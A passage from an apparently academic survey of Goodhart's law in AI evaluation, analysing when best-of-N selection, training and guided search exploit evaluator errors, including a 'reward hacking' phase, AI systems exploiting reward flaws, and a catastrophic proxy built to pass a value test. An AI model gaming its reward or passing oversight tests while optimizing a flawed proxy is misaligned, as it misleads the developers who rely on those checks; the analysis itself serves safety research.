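Where ψ is about 2, an error one unit larger is about e², or seven, times less likely. Let λ be the value that ψ approaches for very large errors. There are three cases:

- λ is infinite, as with Gaussian error. Expected quality approaches the highest possible value.
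- λ is positive and finite, as with Laplace error, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. Expected quality levels off between the average and the maximum.
- λ is zero, as with Student-t, Pareto and lognormal error. Expected quality returns to its average before selection, the prior mean.

All three follow from Bayes' rule. The probability that an output with score s has quality v is proportional to its prior probability times p(s − v), the density of the error that would make up the difference. Crediting the output with one more unit of quality means assuming one unit less of error, which multiplies the likelihood by about e^λ when s is large. If λ is infinite, only the highest quality remains believable. If λ is zero, every level of quality explains the score equally well, so the score no longer reveals anything about quality. In the middle case the limit is

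E[V e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)],

an average that gives better outputs more weight, but only by a fixed factor. The same limits apply to best-of-N as N grows.

Expected quality can also level off under exponential error when quality is unbounded. If quality v is standard Gaussian and the error is exponential with mean 1, the calculation multiplies the Gaussian density by e^v, which moves its centre from 0 to 1. Expected quality therefore never rises more than one standard deviation above the mean, however high the threshold.

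In the simplest example, an answer is equally likely to be wrong (quality 0) or right (quality 1), and the error is symmetric around zero with a scale of 1. The odds that an answer with score s is right are p(s − 1) / p(s), where p is the error's probability density. These odds are e^(s − 1/2) for Gaussian error and ((3 + s²) / (3 + (s − 1)²))² for Student-t error with 3 degrees of freedom. For Laplace error, they are e, about 2.7, at every score of 1 or more. The table converts these odds into the chance that the answer is right.

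| Error | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 10 | Score 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 82% | 99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 60% | 52% |

At a score of 2, the Student-t evaluator does slightly better than the Laplace evaluator, so comparing them there doesn't reveal that it is the dangerous one. An answer it scores is most likely to be right at a score of about 2.3, where the chance is 76%. Above that, a higher score is more evidence of a large evaluator error than of a right answer.

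The highest score that a search of a given size will find also depends on the evaluator. About one answer in 63,000 scores above 5 with Gaussian error, while about one in 110,000 scores above 50 with Student-t error. A search of roughly that size would therefore end with an answer that is 99% likely to be right with Gaussian error and 52% likely with Student-t error.

Best-of-N with the Student-t evaluator works best at N = 11, where the chosen answer is right a little over 70% of the time. Accuracy falls to about 66% at N = 100, 58% at N = 1,000 and 52% at N = 100,000. Gui and colleagues found the same best N whether the error had a scale of 1 or 3. With 1 degree of freedom, which gives a heavier tail, the best N was 5, and with 5 degrees of freedom it was between 22 and 24. In this example, the weight of the tail determines the N at which quality peaks, and the size of the error mainly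 affects how high the peak is.

They also show that if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, expected quality never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of quality. If it is not concave, there is a distribution of quality with just two values for which expected quality falls over some range of scores. Gaussian and Laplace errors meet the concavity condition, but Student-t errors do not.

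The eventual decline in quality may begin only at an N too large to matter in practice. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N up to N = 512 with quality spread evenly over an interval, at six levels of correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95. Student-t errors with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom produced a peak and a decline at all six levels. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512. For both kinds of error, λ = 0 and quality must eventually return to the average, but the gain from selection shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At N = 512, that factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 and 0.81 for ν = 30.

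This difference between the limit and the practical range also makes heavy tails hard to rule out by testing. Mixing even a tiny proportion of heavy-tailed errors into Gaussian ones makes λ zero, so expected quality must eventually return to the average. But if one output in a million receives a heavy-tailed error, the effect on best-of-1000 is at most a thousandth of the range of quality. Gui and colleagues conclude that expected quality could still fall later, however far a developer has measured it rising.

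### Correlation among the top scorers

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same model using the correlation between score and quality among top-scoring outputs. This correlation is near zero under their weak Goodhart's law and negative under their strong one. In their example with exponential error, expected quality levels off as it does in the Laplace case, and the correlation is exactly zero from that point on.

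For Gaussian quality and error, they prove that the correlation also tends to zero, but extremely slowly. When quality and error have equal variance, the correlation is 0.71 among all outputs, 0.30 among the top 1% and 0.19 among the top millionth. It falls because the selected scores are closer together, which makes them a weaker guide to which selected output is better. Stricter selection still raises expected quality, from 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in the top 1% to 3.5 in the top millionth.

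Power-law error makes the correlation negative. Suppose the density of the error falls off as x^(−β), with β above 3 so that the variance is finite. An error known to exceed x then averages x + x/(β − 2), so the expected overshoot grows with x. Among outputs that pass a high threshold m, those of quality g have an average score of

m + (m − g) / (β − 2).

For β = 4 and a threshold of 10, outputs of quality 0 that pass have an average score of 15, while those of quality 1 average 14.5. The worse outputs need a larger error to pass, and the larger the error needed, the further the average error among passing outputs exceeds it.

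With quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this negative correlation appears once the selected fraction shrinks to about ε, the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of quality. The correlation can be as strong as −1/2. As selection tightens, expected quality rises, then falls, then returns to what it would be without selection. From this they derive a cautious rule of thumb that the selected fraction should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between score and quality. Under this rule, the smallest fraction to select is about the top half when the correlation is 0.9 and the top 14% when it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

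The rule depends heavily on the assumed distributions. In one example where quality also had a power-law tail, but a lighter one than the error's, the harmful range began only at about one output in four million, even though ε was 1/256. With Gaussian error, there is no harmful range.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the progression from the weak to the strong regime to choosing machine-learning models by measured performance, and calls optimization in the strong regime "actively harmful". When error is independent of quality, the only harm is losing gains that milder selection had already made.

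El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not solve the case of lognormal error. Their numerical results suggested that expected quality rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, though they warned that the computations might be unreliable. The theorems of Kwa and colleagues and Gui and colleagues show that expected quality returns to the average in the limit, whatever happens at intermediate scores. But with the spread used in those computations, this return happens only at scores too high to matter in practice. At a score of 100, expected quality is still about 0.57, compared with 0.5 for unselected outputs, and an error that large would occur about once in 10⁸² outputs. So although lognormal error is always heavy-tailed, with a small spread it behaves like light-tailed error in any feasible search.

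### When quality is heavy-tailed too

Some outputs may be extraordinarily good, just as some errors are extraordinarily large. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers the case where quality and error both have densities proportional to e^(−√|x|). A very high score is then either almost entirely quality or almost entirely error, with equal probability. If quality has a sufficiently heavier tail than error, Theorem 5 applies with the two swapped. The expected error then returns to its average at very high scores, and nearly all of such a score is quality.

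Power laws show what happens between these cases. Let P(X > x) = 1/x³ and P(V > v) = 1/v^b, with both variables at least 1. The table gives approximate results for outputs that score above a thousand and above a million. "Share due to quality" is the proportion of these outputs in which the huge term is quality rather than error.

| b | Average quality without selection | Share due to quality, score above 1,000 | Expected quality, score above 1,000 | Share due to quality, score above 1,000,000 | Expected quality, score above 1,000,000 |
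|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | nearly all | 3,000 | nearly all | 3,000,000 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 50% | 750 | 50% | 750,000 |
| 3.5 | 1.4 | 3% | 44 | 0.1% | 1,400 |
| 5 | 1.25 | one in a million | 1.25 | one in a trillion | 1.25 |

The row for b = 3.5 is surprising because expected quality grows without limit even though error has the heavier tail. At a score above a million, 99.9% of the selected outputs are ordinary ones with a huge error, but the remaining 0.1% are so good that they keep raising the average. Theorem 5 does not apply because it requires the two tails to differ by more than a factor of t, and here they differ by a factor of only √t. Whether selection has succeeded depends on whether the developer can use a small chance of a superb output or needs the typical selected output to be good.

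This case also reveals a slip in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem on power-law quality and error. They prove that the correlation among top scorers approaches 1 if quality has the heavier tail, and they state that it becomes negative whenever error has the heavier tail. Their formula for tails that are close together contains a constant they call positive, but it is positive only if the two exponents differ by more than one. For b = 3.5 the constant is negative, so the correlation is positive, which agrees with the growth in the table. The corrected boundary matches the one in Theorem 5.

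The effect of the error's scale also depends on the kind of tail. Doubling every error in the power-law example makes very large errors eight times more common. With b = 3, the share due to quality falls from one half to one ninth, but it stays at one ninth however high the threshold goes, so expected quality keeps growing. With densities like e^(−√|x|), by contrast, doubling the errors is enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart, because the odds that a high score comes from error rather than quality grow without limit as the threshold rises.

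In practice, the result depends on whether error or quality has the heavier tail. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers people rating AI-written plans for making AI safe. If the quality of such plans is light-tailed, the raters' errors must not be heavy-tailed, and if quality is heavy-tailed, the errors must not have a much heavier tail. Since nobody knows whether quality is heavy-tailed, the post recommends aiming for evaluators with light-tailed errors, which are safe in both cases.

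In the comments on a follow-up post, a reader suggested that error and quality might both have extremely heavy tails, about equally so, and said that without independence one could justify almost any outcome. The reader also asked why error should have the heavier tail. One of the researchers behind the proofs answered that Goodhart's law is very common in practice, and that most measures work only because people notice when they stop tracking the goal and fix them. The researcher added that AI systems that exploit flaws in their reward often reach very high reward values, but said errors might be smaller than quality if the reward model were as capable as the model it scores and kept receiving new data.

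That measures often stop tracking quality when optimized is only weak evidence that their errors are heavy-tailed. The errors may just as well be light-tailed but larger for bad outputs than for good ones.

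## Proofs for error that depends on quality

When error is independent of quality and very light-tailed, stricter selection keeps finding better outputs. Kwa and colleagues think real evaluators probably violate independence, and warn that intuitively obvious weaker assumptions are not enough to guarantee this result. Without independence, an evaluator with Gaussian error can give its highest scores to average outputs, or even to the worst ones.

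### Unbiased error that is noisier at some levels

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample to one natural replacement for independence, which is to require light-tailed error that averages zero at every level of quality. In their example, quality is standard Gaussian. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 receive Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2, and the evaluator scores all other outputs exactly. An output can score above 5 either because its quality is above 5 or because its quality is between −1 and 1 and it receives a large error. The second case is about 19,000 times more common.

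The counterexample's main point holds, but its published limit is wrong. Kwa and colleagues state that expected quality tends to 0, the average of unselected outputs, as the threshold rises, but it actually tends to 1. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 all have the same amount of noise, so the argument for independent Gaussian error applies within that band, and a high threshold favours outputs with quality close to 1. Expected quality is about 0.74 at a threshold of 1, drops to about 0.32 at a threshold of 4, and then rises slowly towards 1. With independent Gaussian error, it would have grown without limit.

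A small change to the example does make the gain disappear. Let quality be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the evaluator make errors only on outputs of quality 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs of quality 1 always score 1, so only outputs of quality 0 can score above 1. Best-of-N does well at first, reaching an expected quality of 0.67 at N = 5. By N = 100, the batch almost always contains an output of quality 0 that scores above 1, and expected quality falls to 0.004. This happens even though score and quality have a correlation of 0.82 over all outputs and the error is unbiased at every level of quality.

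If the evaluator makes the same errors on outputs of quality −1 instead, only the worst outputs can score above 1. Expected quality then tends to −1, which is worse than choosing at random. The distribution of errors over all outputs is the same in both versions, so measuring the error's tail could not distinguish them.

### When quality and error are jointly Gaussian

The simplest kind of dependence is a correlation between quality and error. Suppose the two have a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and write a for the variance of quality, b for the variance of error and c for their covariance. If c is positive, the evaluator tends to overrate good outputs; if c is negative, it tends to overrate bad ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* proves that for a high threshold m,

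E[V | U > m] ≈ m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

This follows from the same argument as in the independent case. The covariance of quality with the score is a + c, and the variance of the score is a + b + 2c. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the expected gain in quality per unit of score. When scores are Gaussian, nearly all outputs above a very high threshold m lie only slightly above it, so their average score is about m. Setting c to zero gives the formula for independent variables.

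The paper states this result for a > b, where quality varies more than error. The size of the covariance c is at most √(ab), which is less than a in this case, so a + c stays positive and expected quality always rises with the score. If error varies more than quality, c can fall below −a, which makes the slope negative. The table shows the expected quality per unit of score for several covariances.

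| | c = −1.5 | c = −1 | c = 0 | c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality varies more (a = 4, b = 1) | 1.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Error varies more (a = 1, b = 4) | −0.25 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.31 |

In the upper row, a tendency to underrate good outputs makes high scores more trustworthy, because an output needs exceptional quality to score high despite being underrated. At c = −1.5, the top outputs are better than their scores. In the lower row, the effect reverses because the errors are large enough to outweigh the differences in quality.

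With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the average error falls by 1.5 for each extra unit of quality, so outputs of quality 1 score −0.5 on average and those of quality −1 score 0.5. An output that scores 4 has an expected quality of −1 and an expected error of 5. Best-of-100 would choose outputs with an expected quality of about −0.9, and choosing from more samples would lower it further.

However, a developer could easily catch this evaluator. Its scores have a correlation of −0.35 with quality over all outputs, so even a modest random check would show that something was wrong. In the joint Gaussian model, expected quality is a linear function of score, so selection is harmful at N = 1,000 only if it is already harmful at N = 2.

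The paper also shows that the correlation between score and quality among outputs above the threshold tends to zero, regardless of the covariance. It calls Goodhart's law "benign" when this happens but expected quality keeps rising, and "strong" only when expected quality falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" to mean a negative correlation among the highest-scoring outputs.

### Why the noisiest level wins

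Under a joint Gaussian distribution, the average error can change with quality, but its spread can't. Gui and colleagues instead assume that the error averages zero at every level of quality, while its standard deviation σ(v) varies continuously with quality v, which lies within fixed limits. They prove that if σ is largest at a single level of quality, the expected quality of the top-scoring output tends to that level as N grows. If that level is below average, best-of-N ends up worse than random selection.

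Measuring the errors in standard deviations shows why. Suppose good and bad outputs are equally common and both have Gaussian error. Good outputs have quality 1 and an error standard deviation of 1, while bad outputs have quality −1 and an error standard deviation of 1.5. To score 3, a good output needs an error of 2, which is two standard deviations, and a bad output needs an error of 4, which is about 2.7 standard deviations. An output with that score is about seven times more likely to be good than bad. To score 10, a good output needs an error of nine standard deviations and a bad output needs one of only about 7.3, so an output with that score is about 500,000 times more likely to be bad than good.

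The proof compares the same quantities algebraically. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the probability density of score s for an output of quality v is

−s²/(2σ²) + sv/σ² − v²/(2σ²) − log σ,

where σ stands for σ(v). If σ is the same for every output, the term in s² is the same too, and the term sv/σ² favours the best outputs. If σ varies, the term in s² eventually outweighs all the others, and it favours the level with the largest σ. Quality itself appears only in terms that grow more slowly.

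Gui and colleagues extend this to scores for right and wrong answers whose densities fall off roughly like e^(−k·s^r), with k and r allowed to differ between the two groups. The group with the heavier tail, meaning the smaller r, supplies almost all of the extreme scores. If the tails have the same shape, the group with the larger spread does. A higher average score matters only if shape and spread are both equal.

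The same ordering explains the corrected limit in the counterexample by Kwa and colleagues. All outputs between −1 and 1 tie for the largest spread, so quality breaks the tie and the limit is 1.

Evaluators could easily have uneven noise of this kind. For example, an evaluator's errors might scale with the magnitude of an output's quality V, so that its score is V(1 + ε) with ε Gaussian. The scores are then noisiest for outputs whose quality is farthest from zero in either direction. If the worst possible output is farther from zero than the best, best-of-N tends to the worst one as N grows.

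Gui and colleagues also simulated uneven noise at finite N. They spread quality evenly over an interval, with a standard deviation of 1, and made the noise about seven times as large for the worst outputs as for the best. They tried evaluators with six different correlations between score and quality. For four of them, expected quality rose and then clearly fell by N = 512. The largest fall was 1.94 standard deviations of quality, enough to leave the selected outputs worse than random ones. One of these four evaluators still had a ranking accuracy of 83%. When they reversed the pattern so that the best outputs had the most noise, quality was highest at N = 512 in all six cases.

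When errors are larger on some answers than on others, light tails can do more damage than heavy ones. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common, and the errors on wrong answers are twice as large. If the errors are Gaussian, the chance that a top-scoring answer is right tends to zero. If they have a power-law tail with P(X > x) proportional to 1/x³, doubling their size makes extreme errors only eight times (2³) as common, so the chance that a top-scoring answer is right tends to one in nine. Both results are worse than choosing at random, which would be right half the time.

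### A heavy-tailed example with a light-tailed cause

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* constructs an example in which expected quality falls to its minimum although the error is heavy-tailed overall. Quality is exponential with mean 1, so the worst possible output has quality 0. An output of quality v has an error greater than x with probability

P(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)),

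for x above η, the smallest possible error. Here b controls the shape of the tail and is not a variance. With η = 1 and b = 3, an output of quality 1 has an error above 3 about once in 3,000 times. An output of quality 0.01 does so 92% of the time.

Averaging over all levels of quality gives P(X > x) = (η/x)^(b−1), a power law. The paper proves that for a high threshold m,

E[V | U > m] ≈ (η/m)^(b−1).

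With η = 1 and a threshold of 100, expected quality is about 0.0001 for b = 3 and 0.000001 for b = 4, compared with 1 for unselected outputs. A larger b gives the error a lighter tail, so in this example quality falls faster with the lighter tail. By contrast, when error is independent of quality, a heavier tail makes selection fail.

We can infer little about tails in general from this result, because b also sets how strongly error depends on quality. The average error is finite only if b is above 2, and for any such b the errors at each fixed level of quality are light-tailed. With b = 3, for instance, they fall off as fast as a Gaussian. The heavy tail appears only when the levels are mixed, because the worst outputs are again the noisiest, with very widely spread errors when quality is close to zero.

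How fast expected quality falls also depends on how one measures selection. At high thresholds, almost every selected output scores high because of error, so the fraction of all outputs that pass is about (η/m)^(b−1), which is also the expression for expected quality. If a developer keeps the top 1 in 10,000 outputs, their expected quality is therefore about 1 in 10,000 whether b is 3 or 4. A lighter tail makes expected quality fall faster per unit of score, but in the limit it makes no difference to best-of-N, which uses only the ranking.

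### Right answers against wrong ones

When answers are either right or wrong, the analysis is more direct because only the score distributions of the two groups matter. Yano and colleagues compare the best-scoring right answer with the best-scoring wrong one. If a proportion p of answers is right, a large batch of N contains about Np right answers and N(1 − p) wrong ones.

Besides typically lying about σ√(2 log m) above the mean, the highest of m Gaussian draws fluctuates around that value by about σ/√(2 log m). Write μc and σc for the mean and standard deviation of correct answers' scores, and μw and σw for those of wrong answers' scores. For large N, the typical lead of the right answers is approximately

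(μc − μw) + (σc − σw)√(2 log N).

As N grows, the term from the difference in spread dominates and the fluctuations shrink, so the group with the larger spread eventually wins almost every time. If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher average wins in the limit, because its lead stays fixed while the fluctuations shrink.

The theorem by Yano and colleagues applies the same comparison to nearly any continuous distribution. The success rate tends to 1 if the right answers' lead grows without limit relative to the size of the fluctuations, and to 0 if the wrong answers' lead does. Otherwise, the success rate tends to a value between 0 and 1. For Gaussian scores, this happens only if the two groups have identical distributions.

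Selection can succeed here even when the scores as a whole are heavy-tailed. If right answers have the heavier upper tail, they supply the extreme scores, and selection keeps improving.

#### Four patterns as N grows

The effect of drawing a second answer depends on how often a right answer outscores a wrong one. Call this probability q. A batch of two leads to a right answer if both are right, or if one is right and it wins. The success rate is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p)q, compared with p for a single answer, and the difference is

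p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

A second answer thus helps whenever q is above one half, which for Gaussian scores means whenever right answers score higher on average than wrong ones. The spread determines what happens at very large N. Yano and colleagues use q and the spread to define four phases, shown here for Gaussian scores with unequal spreads.

| Right answers' average score | Right answers' spread | From N = 1 to N = 2 | Success rate in the limit | Typical pattern |
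|---|---|---|---|---|
| higher | larger | rises | 1 | steady improvement |
| lower | larger | falls | 1 | decline, then recovery |
| higher | smaller | rises | 0 | improvement, then decline |
| lower | smaller | falls | 0 | steady decline |

The third pattern is called reward hacking. It is the hardest of the four to notice because the evaluator appears to work in pairwise comparisons and small batches. A small test could also lead a developer to discard an evaluator with the second pattern, even though it would do very well at large N.

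A success rate that tends to 1 may do so slowly. A perfect evaluator fails only if every answer is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N, so its failure rate falls exponentially with N. Yano and colleagues find that when scores are Gaussian and right answers have a larger spread than wrong answers, the failure rate falls roughly as a power of N, with exponent (σc/σw)² − 1. If the spread is 1.3 times as large for right answers, the exponent is 0.69. Ten times as many samples then cut the failure rate by a factor of about five, ignoring more slowly changing terms.

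#### Where the decline begins

In the third pattern, the wrong answers' lead appears when the difference in spread cancels the difference in averages. Setting the typical highest scores equal gives

√(2 log N) = (μc − μw) / (σw − σc),

and solving for N gives the crossover size

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

If right answers score 1 point higher on average and wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation 0.3 points larger, n* is about 259. If the difference in standard deviation is 0.2 points instead, n* rises to about 270,000, and if it is 0.5, n* falls to about 7. An error of 0.1 points in estimating this difference can therefore change the estimated crossover a thousandfold.

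Yano and colleagues describe n* as a leading-order approximation to the crossover, not as the best N, although they report that it matched the best N well in simulations. But n* can be far from both. In one example, right answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3, and there are equal numbers of each. Direct calculation shows that the success rate peaks at about 71% with N around 15. It falls to 64% by n* = 259 and returns to 50%, the rate for random selection, only when N exceeds 3,000. With a million samples it is about 14%.

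The approximation misses the peak because it estimates when wrong answers overtake right ones, whereas the success rate starts to fall as soon as the right answers' advantage begins to shrink. Its estimate of the crossover is also inaccurate because the formula for the typical highest score converges slowly. The formula for n* also omits p, even though a rarer kind of answer has fewer chances to produce an extreme score.

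Analyzing individual scores avoids these approximations. Gui and colleagues point out that the odds that an answer with score s is right equal the odds before scoring multiplied by Λ(s), the probability density of s among right answers divided by its density among wrong ones. This holds for any pair of distributions. In the example above, Λ peaks at 2.7 at a score of about 2.4, where an answer has a 73% chance of being right. It falls to 1 at a score of about 4.6, and higher scores are evidence against the answer.

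The score at which Λ falls to 1 does not depend on how common right answers are. On a harder question where only 10% of answers are right, the most favourable score would raise the chance that an answer is right to 23%, but scores above 4.6 would still lower it below 10%. A developer with enough labelled answers can estimate Λ near the top of the score range without assuming a distribution. This takes many more answers than measuring the two averages, because only about one answer in 6,500 in this example scores above 4.6.

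### Overrated outputs with fixed scores

Selection can also fail when the score has no random component. Many evaluators give the same output the same score every time, so for a finite set of outputs with distinct scores, best-of-N settles on the highest-scoring output as N grows. That output can have any quality, and this failure does not depend on the tail of the error distribution.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two have base probabilities of 49% each and acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a base probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4. The evaluator ranks the two common answers correctly but scores the rare one above both because of a spurious feature. Score and acceptability are still positively correlated over the base distribution.

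The paper uses the example to analyse training, but the results of best-of-N are also easy to calculate from it. The rare answer wins whenever it appears in the batch, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^N. Otherwise the best answer wins unless all N draws produce the middling one. Expected acceptability is 0.743 for a single draw and peaks at 0.844 with N = 4. It falls below the single-draw value at N = 19, reaches 0.47 at N = 100, and tends to 0.4 as N grows.

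Whether true reward improves before it declines depends on how common the overrated output is. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two evaluators on the same five outputs, calculating best-of-N exactly for N up to 4,096. With the evaluator that overrates two rare, poor outputs, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 as N grows, then falls towards 0.10. The other evaluator most overrates a poor output that is already common, and true reward falls from the start.

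The paper finds a similar pattern when an optimizer adjusts the output probabilities directly, under a penalty for concentrating them. With the evaluator that overrates rare outputs, true reward rises to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40 as optimization pressure increases. The evaluator that overrates a common output again does harm from the start.

Because the overrated output is rare, best-of-N is unlikely to select it when batches are small. Rarity protects much less against a method that can raise the output's probability or search for it directly.

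## Search that looks for evaluator mistakes

Suppose an evaluator vastly overrates one output in a billion. Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so best-of-1000 has about a one-in-a-million chance of returning one of these outputs. Training has no such cap. Under the KL-penalised objective with β = 1, an output that the evaluator overrates by 30 points becomes about 10¹³ times as likely relative to an ordinary output that scores zero. At the optimum, overrated outputs would outnumber ordinary ones by about 10,000 to one.

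A million draws from the base model would have only a 0.1% chance of including a flawed output, so a real training run reaches these outputs only if something leads it to them. Guided search, which uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, may do this. Suppose an output triggers the flaw when it has nine independent features, each present in one output in ten. Random sampling needs about a billion draws to produce all nine. If each feature raises the score a little by itself, a search that varies one feature at a time and keeps every improvement needs about 90 tries. But if the score changes only when all nine are present, earlier scores give no guidance, and the search does no better than random sampling.

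### Sampled errors and searched errors

When an evaluator always gives the same output the same score, the tail of its error X depends on the distribution of outputs. P(X > x) is the probability that an output drawn from the base distribution has an error above x. Training changes that distribution, so it changes the tail even if the evaluator stays the same.

In the example above, suppose the error is standard Gaussian on all the other outputs. A developer who checked a million outputs would have a 99.9% chance of seeing only Gaussian error. That sample would accurately predict the error under best-of-1000, but not under a search that can reach the flaw. For such a search, the size of the largest reachable error matters more than its frequency in a sample. Guarantees for best-of-N that assume a fixed base distribution therefore do not apply to a process that changes that distribution.

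Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of adversarial Goodhart. In one, adversarial misalignment, an agent with its own aims acts first, knowing which measure someone else will use to choose. Suppose a supplier wants to sell its high-margin products, and margins are unrelated to quality or to the buyer's rating errors. The supplier offers only high-margin products that the buyer greatly overrates and low-margin products that the buyer greatly underrates. Half the products on offer may still have low margins, so the selection looks balanced, but nearly all the buyer's top scores go to high-margin products.

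In the other form, the cobra effect, someone rewards an agent according to the measure, and the agent raises it through a cause that was constant or unobserved when the measure was chosen. Training a model on an evaluator's score has this structure. If a feature never varied in the data the evaluator is based on, those data contain no evidence about how the evaluator will score outputs in which that feature changes.

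A search can exploit an evaluator's mistakes without malice or any understanding of the evaluator. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) concluded that proxies (measures that stand in for the real goal) need adversarial robustness, because optimizers as well as adversaries can game them. An adversarially robust proxy stays reliable on inputs chosen to make it fail, which is a much stricter standard than accuracy on a random sample.

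### Scores that leave something out

A search can also do harm without finding any strange output, by moving resources from things the score omits to things it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a person who wants more of several attributes of the world. The attributes compete for resources, and each has a lowest possible value. A robot receives a score that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest, and it eventually raises that score as high as possible.

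If the process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that counts toward the score. The score would then increase, so the state could not have been final.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither feature can go below zero. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a true value of 6.64. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, true value falls from 6 to 4.25.

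If beauty can fall as low as −10, the robot drains it to that minimum, even though the freed resources raise happiness only from 4.25 to 4.32. True value drops to about −5.7. Happiness can never exceed 4.32 here, while the loss of beauty is limited only by its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem generalises this result: whenever a condition called compactness holds, proxy optimization can become arbitrarily harmful if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. Roughly, compactness means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

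Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system optimizes only revenue and engagement quality. If these start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, true value can rise from 16 to 20 as the four attributes even out, but it then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero. The example does not meet the conditions of their second theorem, although they say it does. The theorem needs a constraint that keeps loosening as an attribute falls, but the square of an attribute rises again once the attribute drops below zero. The system therefore gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero, and the loss stays limited.

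Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong as an account of when proxies fail. It is too weak because the features' minimum values can prevent optimization from doing any harm. In the happiness example with both minimums at zero, a world that starts with 2 of each feature has a true value of 4, and maximising happiness raises it to 4.25. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every measure of true value that has a floor, but optimization can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

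Omitting an attribute can also be harmless. Suppose instead that the attributes trade off one for one, with x + y ≤ 5, and that beauty is worth twice as much as happiness. Then a robot that maximises beauty alone also maximises true value. The resource argument holds only if the omitted attribute becomes worth more than whatever its resources can produce elsewhere. Omission alone does not guarantee this, though diminishing returns make it likely.

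### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask which imperfect proxies would be safe under any amount of optimization. They call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions), the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

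One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the robot must commit to a fixed set of rooms, a proxy that assigns 1 each to the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

If the robot can also act at random, even the two-room proxy becomes hackable. A robot that cleans the whole house one day in five and otherwise does nothing averages 0.4 on the proxy and 0.6 in true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day gets 0 on the proxy but 1 in true reward.

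Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when all policies, including randomised ones, are available. The only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, and trivial cases in which one of the two rewards is constant. Expected reward is an average, so mixing the worst policy with the best in different proportions produces every value in between. The kitchen-only policy is no better than the worst policy under the proxy, but a third of the way from worst to best under the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks any mixture between those two points above the kitchen-only policy, while the true reward ranks it below.

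Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not remove the problem. But for any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

Calling a proxy hackable is a very weak criticism. Any policy that fully maximises the two-room proxy cleans the attic and the bedroom, so it earns at least 2 of the 3 available points. A robot that cleans each room half the time averages 1.5. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimisation that produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy, and the two-room proxy is safe by that standard. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

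### Tiny differences with catastrophic results

Even under the stricter standard, being close to the true values is not enough. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who test an agent's values before letting it optimize the world. The agent fails if its values differ from human values by more than a tolerance α on at least a fraction β of sampled states. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it ever harder, by any method, drives expected human value to its minimum.

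They prove that for any positive α and β, however small, some catastrophic proxy passes the test. Their model treats the world as a continuous, bounded space of states. To construct the proxy, they start from the human values and add a narrow spike at the worst state that reaches the highest possible score. They then trim the other top scores slightly so that the spike is the unique maximum. Narrowing the spike makes it as rare in the sample as the test requires, without lowering its peak.

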